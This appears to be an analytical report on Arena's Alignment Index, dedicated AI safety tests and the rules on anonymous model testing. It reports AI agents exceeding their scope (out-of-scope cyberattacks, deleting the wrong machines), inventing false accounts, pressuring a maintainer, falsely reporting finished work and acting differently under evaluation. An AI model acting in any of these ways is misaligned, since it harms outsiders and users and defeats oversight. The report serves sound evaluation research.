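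Suppose that a model misreports its work in 2% of sessions, and that a judge catches 90% of these cases but also wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions. The share of sessions it flags would be

0.90 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% ≈ 3.8%

More than half of the flagged sessions would be false alarms. A model that misreported its work half as often would have about 2.9% of its sessions flagged, so a twofold difference in misreporting would appear as a difference of about 30% in flagged sessions. The judge would still rank the two models correctly if it made the same mistakes with both. The ranking could be wrong if, for example, the judge was more likely to flag models that wrote long reports.

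The choice of judge may also matter. In research published a week before the index, Arena found that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. This bias may not carry over to spotting unauthorised actions, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. But if a model from one of the ranked companies does the judging, readers should know which one.

Researchers can check a judge by having people label a sample of the same cases, as *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) did for tests of 24 leading models in difficult situations. In that study, models that scored high in one category of behaviour tended to score high in others, which gives some support to combining several measures into one index. But even the best models had weaknesses in particular categories, which a single score would hide.

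### First results

Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that alignment was improving between generations. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, called the ranking preliminary and reported that several OpenAI models were at the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

Arena had only recently added the three models it named to its agent leaderboard: Grok 4.7 on 24 September, Claude Opus 5.5 on 27 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 2 October, six days before it published the index. Unless Arena also counted sessions from before those dates, it had at most two weeks of evidence on each model. As with any ranking, the leaders' scores are more likely to fall than to rise as more sessions are added.

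Newer models may be more careful, but some of the improvement could also come from a change in users' tasks if the older models' sessions took place earlier. Newer models might also write reports that a judge finds more convincing. Checking a sample of sessions against the files and command output they left behind would help separate these explanations.

The index has an important advantage over studies of ordinary coding logs because Arena assigns models at random, whereas people in those studies choose their own. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable because each model had a different, non-random set of sessions. Random assignment largely solves this problem.

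A model can also do well on one of Arena's agent rankings and less well on another. On 22 November, Claude Opus 5.5 was second on Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) and GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th, each at its maximum setting. Six weeks earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol had been among the leaders on alignment, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. The dates and sets of models differ, so the comparison is rough, but a company choosing an agent by its coding score could easily overlook its record on permissions.

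Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, so outside checks are especially important. Researchers would need samples of flagged and unflagged sessions, with the judge's reasons, to find out how often Arena's labels are right.

### Whether codenamed models take part

Arena says every model on the main agent ranking is available in Agent Mode, but Agent Mode could also include unreleased models that are not on the ranking. Battles show users at least a codename after they vote, but Agent Mode shows no name, so a user could work with an unreleased model for hours without knowing it.

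The public record does not show whether Arena collected agent sessions with models before they were announced. The models it added to its agent leaderboard between June and October appear in its changelog under product names. For example, it added GLM-5.3-Flash on 31 August, five days after Z.ai confirmed that developers had used the model as Ox Alpha. Gemini 4 Argon offers a stronger hint of earlier testing, because Arena listed it on 30 September, the day Google announced it, according to 9to5Google. Arena may have collected sessions before the announcement, but it could also have gathered a small number within hours, or used the automated ratings it had introduced in July for models still waiting for human votes.

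Some entries on the *Coding Index*, including Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, are labeled "Preliminary". Under Arena's rules for battles, that label marks scores from when a model was anonymous, but on an agent ranking it might only mean that a model has had few sessions. The models that Arena highlighted when it launched the Alignment Index were all named products. None of this shows that a codenamed model has received a public alignment score before release.

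If a provider tested a codenamed model this way, its endpoint would receive the user's instructions and the tool results the model needed for its next step, so the provider could look for unauthorised actions without waiting for Arena's index.

### What dedicated tests found in 2026

In a dedicated safety test, the testers choose a particular hazard, build a situation in which it could occur, often switch off some safeguards, and run the model many times. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, Anthropic was mainly interested in the models' propensity for harmful action. It wanted to know the most concerning things they might try when given the chance, "rather than focusing on the real-world likelihood of such opportunities arising", as VentureBeat quoted it. A failure rate from such a test therefore does not predict how often users will see the failure.

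The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, The Next Web reported.

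At Astra's rate, nine runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The comparison with the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is useful even if the situation was artificial, but the difference between them has two possible explanations. Astra may have been more willing to go beyond its assignment, or it may have succeeded at attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol also tried but failed to complete. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

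In late September, OpenAI shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a clear example of a safety test changing a release. However, the report gives less evidence about the model than AISI's evaluation does, because it does not show how often the model exceeded its scope or what it did. By 22 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was in sixth place on Arena's *Coding Index*.

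OpenAI had found less dramatic failures of the same kind when it simulated deploying GPT-5.6 on its internal traffic. According to the model's system card, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later wrote that unsaved work might have been lost.

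### When a test reaches the real world

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. The actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated.

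One agent researched the maintainer of an open-source project and created false accounts to simulate support for its proposals. It also messaged real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code, according to Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)*. The agent had not escaped from a sandbox. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers to measure the most it could do.

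GPT-5.6 Sol had been on Arena's agent leaderboard for three weeks when AISI published its report, so this was not strictly a pre-release test. But it shows how far an agent may go when testers give it a difficult goal and few restrictions. It also shows that a dedicated test, like an arena test, can expose outsiders to harm. The outsiders in this case had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. To look for others, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training environments and other records. It first checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

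Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the search, but four are too few to measure how many incidents it would miss. An incident that left no recognisable trace of internet access would never have reached the second stage. Arena could apply the same method to its agent sessions, using a filter that takes little compute to find sessions with deletions or outgoing messages, then a judge to review those sessions more carefully.

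### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Clues might include an implausible story, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave or a company that doesn't seem to exist. If the model then behaves more carefully than usual, the test will underestimate the danger.

A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulation. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but its actions were reaching real systems. A model that believes this may treat an attack as a harmless exercise, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it knew that real people were involved. Similarly, according to Mondaq, AISI could not yet establish when the agent in its own incident understood that it was acting in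 the real world.

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. They can learn more by running the same task twice, once with an obvious sign that it is a test and once without, and comparing what the model does.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* argues that studying failures in ordinary work avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because the user really does want the code. This is a good reason to study logged sessions, since researchers don't have to invent a convincing situation. The same argument applies to much of what people do in Agent Mode.

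Arena's sessions only partly avoid the problem. Some visitors come to try out models rather than to get work done, and their requests may read like tests. The sandbox may also look like a test environment to a model trained in many similar ones. In addition, a provider knows which requests come from Arena and could give its model different hidden instructions for them.

### Opportunity, stakes and control

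Ordinary tasks are more natural than tests partly because they rarely offer a tempting opportunity to do harm. A user who wants a television schedule has no reason to give the agent a rival's password or threaten to replace it with another model. An agent can complete thousands of such tasks without showing how it would act in those situations. A high Alignment Index score is evidence that a model seldom oversteps in everyday work, but not that it is safe to give it more power.

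The stakes in the first edition of the index were also fairly low. When users connect a code repository to Agent Mode, the agent works on a copy and proposes changes for them to review before merging. Arena raised the stakes on 27 October, when it let users connect Gmail, Google Drive, calendars and other services. If an agent sends an email without permission, discarding the sandbox does not undo the damage. Later editions of the index could therefore reveal more serious failures, but those failures would affect real users.

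Agents have already caused harm outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which the human maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change. The agent responded by publishing a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. It was running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions. The conflict was not staged, but an analyst looking only at completed user tasks might easily have missed what happened to the maintainer.

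Dedicated tests make it easier to find the cause of a failure because researchers can repeat the same situation and change one detail, such as the wording of a prohibition. Arena's random assignment allows a fair comparison of models across many tasks, but users bring different tasks, so the same situation rarely recurs. Arena may therefore learn that one model deletes files without permission more often than another, but not what triggers the deletions.

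*Agents of Chaos* combined some strengths of both methods. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers worked with live agents under ordinary and adversarial conditions. They documented eleven cases, including destructive actions and the disclosure of sensitive information. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. A judge who reads only the conversation would miss this failure if nothing in it revealed the system's true state. The study shows what can happen when informed people look for failures, but eleven selected cases cannot establish how common each problem is.

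### What each method would have caught

A dedicated test could have caught the most common failures in Arena's sessions if it had included everyday work. OpenAI's simulation with internal traffic caught an agent interfering with the wrong machines, which Arena would classify as an unauthorised action. A test limited to cyberattacks would have missed a model that falsely claims to have run routine checks. Scripted tests may also be weak at finding false attribution, because it is most likely in long sessions where a user changes their mind and the model fails to track what they approved.

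Arena would probably not have detected the attacks that AISI saw from GPT-6 Astra. The attacks fit the definition of an unauthorised action, but they occurred in a cybersecurity task with the classifiers switched off. Arena's users rarely set such tasks, its terms prohibit attempts to obtain malicious code, and a provider would normally leave its safeguards on. Ninety thousand ordinary sessions could easily include none that gave a model a similar opportunity to attack.

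The false accounts in AISI's other evaluation would have been hard to catch for a different reason. Two of the three failures in Arena's index are false claims about what the user said or whether the work is done, so a message that deceives an outsider would count only if the judge decided that the user had not authorised it. If a user asked an agent to win support for a proposal and the agent invented supporters, a judge checking only whether it had followed instructions might find nothing wrong.

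Logged agent sessions and dedicated safety tests overlap most in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI shelved the model for exceeding its authorised scope, and Arena's index measures the same kind of failure in everyday work. If Astra overstepped often in ordinary tasks, a few thousand agent sessions under a codename could have revealed it. Those sessions would have run on the files of people who did not know which model they were using. Arena's high score for GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same version number, would not have been a substitute because Sol is a different model.

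## Written rules: what platforms, laws and company policies require

The arena's rules, the law and a provider's own safety policy determine what it must do before testing a codenamed model. These documents show what companies have promised or what legislators require, but not whether anyone complied.

### How Arena's policy changed

LMSYS (2024) published a policy on 1 March 2024, updated on 31 May, that let providers test unreleased models anonymously. The platform shared each result privately with the provider, along with up to 20% of the votes. The May text may differ from the March version, but Willison quoted the clause on anonymous tests on 30 April 2024, so it was public a year before *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as Arena has maintained. The clause did not mention testing several variants.

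In mid-2025, LMArena added permission for all providers to test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints". Its policy of 8 September 2025 introduced a minimum number of votes and the "preliminary" label (LMArena, 2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, added a way to publish a model's score before its general release.

| Rule | May 2024 | Mid-2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
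|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants per provider | Not mentioned | Several, as capacity allows | Several, as capacity allows | Several, as capacity allows |
| Votes needed | Until the rating stabilises | Until the rating stabilises | At least 1,000 | At least 1,000 |
| Score from the anonymous period | No special label | No special label | Preliminary until enough fresh votes | Preliminary until enough fresh votes |
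| Data for the provider of an unreleased model | Rating and up to 20% of votes | Rating and up to 20% of votes | Results and conversation data, with no stated limit | Results and conversation data, with no stated limit |
| How often public models appear | No rule | No rule | More often if their score is high or uncertain | About equally often, with adjustments |
| Tested and released models identical | No rule | No rule | No rule | Written confirmation, for early releases only |

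The preliminary label appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September 2025, according to Arena's changelog. The policy doesn't define "enough" fresh votes or specify whether Arena discards the earlier ones. Arena can discard them. On 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog. It could do the same for every codenamed model on the day of its release.

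The rules on data have become more favorable to providers. In 2024, the conversations that a provider received were a subset of those the platform planned to release to everyone, so the provider's only advantage was getting them earlier. The mid-2025 policy did not include that guarantee, but LMArena promised at the time to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, with the models' names but not necessarily the prompts. The September policy mentions only "a fraction of the data".

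### When the tested and released models must match

After the Llama 4 mismatch, Arena promised to revise its policies. The mid-2025 version required a listed model's endpoint to stay the same, but only if a third party ran it, so the rule did not cover a provider such as Meta running its own model.

The April 2026 policy adds requirements for models whose score appears before their general release. The provider must offer the model in Arena's Direct Chat, where users choose a model by name, and publicly commit to a general release within two weeks of the score. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model from the leaderboard until the model is retested.

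A provider that tests anonymously and publishes no score until release doesn't have to give this confirmation. The leaderboard accepts only publicly available models, so listing a version that nobody else can use would still break the rules. But the policy doesn't describe any check that the votes from the anonymous period were for the model that was released. Arena could compare answers from the two endpoints, but small differences would be hard to tell from the normal randomness in a model's output.

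Even with identical weights, the tested model and the product may behave differently. Under the April policy, a provider could choose the system prompt for a public model's test, and a different system prompt in the product may make it more or less willing to answer a risky question.

A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is undated but covers Agent Mode, whose leaderboard opened in June 2026. It drops the sentence about system prompts and restricts the leaderboard to "first-party foundation models" available to the global public. It still sets no limit on variants. The section on unreleased models does not confine anonymous tests to battles, so the policy appears to permit codenamed models in Agent Mode, though this doesn't show that Arena has tested any there.

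### The five recommendations of The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues sent Arena five recommendations before they published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The table compares these with Arena's latest policy.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena must complete and publish tests of public models, but private results stay private | Not adopted |
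| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Several variants, subject to capacity | Not adopted |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models for several reasons, with no balance between licences | Not adopted |
| Choose the pairs whose next vote would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually appear equally often, with adjustments | Partly adopted |
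| Disclose which models have been removed | A public list of models retired from battles | Adopted |

Arena adopted the recommendation that would harm its customers least, which was to list retired models, since such a list reveals nothing about a company's plans. Publishing every private score would let competitors see what a company was building and how well it worked, and some providers would probably stop testing on Arena. The researchers accepted that anonymity before a release has a legitimate purpose. As a compromise, Arena could publish the number of variants and their scores once the provider has released one of them, as Willison suggested.

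The fourth recommendation is harder to classify. The September 2025 rule took uncertainty into account but also favoured models with high scores, while the newer rule gives public models roughly equal exposure. Equal exposure should help small developers, though it doesn't direct votes to the pairs where they are most useful. The newer rule also covers only public models, and Arena has published no rule for dividing the battles of unreleased models among providers.

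In July 2025, Arena also began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often when it calculates scores. According to the policy, this keeps scores unbiased regardless of how often each model appears. This reweighting can correct for unequal exposure but not for selection bias.

### What users agree to

Anyone who uses Arena's site, even to browse, accepts its terms. The terms give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use visitors' prompts and the answers they receive, including for profit.

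These terms work badly for codenamed models. Users must review and follow any additional conditions set by the AI services they use, and Arena's privacy policy refers them to each provider's own policy on data use. When the provider is unnamed, users can't look up its policy or make an informed choice about who receives the data they have agreed to share.

The terms also prohibit automated tools that extract the names or identifiers of AI services. The program that Singh and colleagues used to count private variants would break that rule today, so an outsider would need Arena's permission to repeat the audit.

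Similarly, the privacy notice of Design Arena, another comparison site, allows it to share prompts and answers with model developers after removing personal identifiers (Design Arena, 2026).

OpenRouter has separate conditions for stealth models. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a log of changes to companies' terms, noted in July that users now had to accept an additional licence agreement. The 14 September version of that agreement, OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), states more explicitly than Arena's terms that users get free access in return for their content. A model's listing must indicate whether the provider will train on the content. If so, the provider receives and keeps all of it. By contrast, OpenRouter itself normally stores prompts and answers only if the user opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

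Under the agreement, providers see a scrambled identifier instead of a user's name, and OpenRouter promises to prohibit them by contract from trying to identify anyone. Providers may use the content only to train, evaluate and improve the stealth models involved. Users must not submit health, financial or other sensitive information, and they must have permission from anyone else whose data they submit. A developer who connects a coding agent to a customer's files could easily break these rules without noticing.

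Some of the restrictions would hamper independent safety research. Users may not bypass safety measures, which rules out jailbreak tests. They also may not publicly share "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model, a phrase the agreement doesn't define. CTGT didn't try to defeat a safeguard when it asked matched questions about Chinese politics, but a cautious researcher might hesitate to publish similar results about a stealth model today.

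### Whether a test is a deployment in California and New York

Two American states require developers to publish safety information about the largest models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act will be enforced from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so many models on an arena fall outside them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts other companies' models is not a "frontier developer" under the New York law, so Arena has none of these duties.

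In New York, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. California has a similar requirement, which the lawyer Rajesh De describes in *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* as a duty to post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties.

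The definition of "deploy" determines whether a codenamed model needs a report. Under New York Senate bill S8828, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". California's definition has the same exception. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reported that New York's lawmakers replaced much of their original act with text similar to California's.

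New York's original wording counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment. Its exception for evaluation, in the New York State Senate's text, did not require evaluation to be the primary purpose. The amended wording matters when a test has several purposes, because a provider may want to measure its model, collect training data and attract publicity at the same time.

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether an anonymous arena test falls within the exception. A provider could argue that it does because Arena's business is evaluation, the test produces a rating, and the provider withdraws the model afterwards. Using the conversations to improve the model would count as development. The exception also concerns the developer's purpose in providing access, so it may not matter that a visitor only wanted help with an essay.

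The opposite view is that the visitors are third parties who use the model for their own purposes, and that some will act on its answers. If collecting feedback were enough to make a public release an evaluation, the exception could cover almost any release. Legislators could reasonably have meant it for specialist testers, who know which model they are testing and what to look for.

The provider has the better argument for an ordinary series of battles. That argument is much weaker for a stealth listing that processes trillions of tokens of everyday coding work, although a provider that trains on those conversations could still say the purpose is development. It is weakest for Arena's early-release route, where the test looks like the first stage of a launch because the provider has announced the model and people can choose it by name.

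Treating every anonymous test as a deployment would largely end the practice for covered models, because the developer would have to publish a report on its own website while using a codename to hide its involvement. If the variants differed substantially, the report might need to cover each one. A legislature that wanted to keep anonymous tests could instead require developers to send the regulator a confidential report before the test.

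New York's incident-reporting duty applies even if a test is not a deployment. Developers must report a critical safety incident involving any of their frontier models within 72 hours of learning of it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident covers only extreme events, such as a loss of control that causes injury, so dangerous medical advice to one visitor would probably not qualify.

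If a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report it unless the deception happened in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. An arena test is not designed for that, so the same deception could be exempt in a dedicated safety test but reportable on Arena, even if the arena test counts as an evaluation for the purpose of deployment.

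Both laws also express the intent that developers take due care in developing and deploying frontier models, in proportion to the foreseeable risks. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) presents this as a statement of intent, not a specific duty to test a model before arena visitors can use it.

### Placing on the market in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties for general-purpose models begin instead when a provider places a model on the market, meaning that it first makes the model available in the Union. This includes models that a provider supplies for use, even free of charge, as part of a commercial activity. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention programming interfaces as one way to place a model on the market.

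The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how that phrase applies to a general-purpose chatbot model. An arena test appears to qualify, since members of the public use the model for whatever they like. However, the Act defines real-world testing in terms of AI systems with an intended purpose, and its detailed rules for such tests concern high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment.

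A provider could therefore argue that an arena test is pre-market development. A regulator could answer that the provider is a business supplying a model to people in the EU for use, even if the model is free and has a codename. There appears to be no ruling on the question. The regulator's argument is stronger in the EU than in New York or California, because the Act has no general exception for access whose primary purpose is evaluation.

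The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories that provide the most capable models commit to a full assessment of systemic risks before placing a model on the market, and to lighter evaluations during development at points they define. The Code suggests user access as one basis for choosing these points. The start of an arena test would be an obvious choice, but the Code does not specifically require it. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

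### Company safety frameworks

New York requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Anonymous testing gives outsiders access before the official release, so if it does not count as deployment, neither part of this requirement covers it. A large developer could still commit in its framework to testing for dangerous capabilities before any outside user has access. The state's attorney general could enforce that commitment by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million for the developer's first violation of its framework and up to $3 million for later violations.

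The frameworks that the main companies published in 2025 had no specific rule for codenamed models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered every frontier model it planned to deploy externally. It could be read as requiring testing either before an arena trial or only before the eventual launch. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was clearer about timing. If a model reached a critical capability level, the company had to approve a safety case before making the model generally available. A limited anonymous test would normally come earlier.

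Meta's framework of the same month came closest to prohibiting a risky arena test. Meta would not release a model it judged high-risk and would limit access to a core research team, which would exclude an arena's visitors. But that restriction applied only if Meta had assessed the model before the test began. Anthropic's 2025 policy tied safeguards against misuse to deployment and set separate standards for protecting model weights. It did not specifically address anonymous public tests either.

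System cards are the safety documents that companies publish with their models. No prominent one seems to report safety findings from an arena test, with the number of conversations reviewed and the failures found. New York's law would not require such a report. A large developer must disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but a site that collects votes on which answer people prefer has not assessed those risks. The developer could therefore comply in full without mentioning that thousands of people had already used the model under another name.
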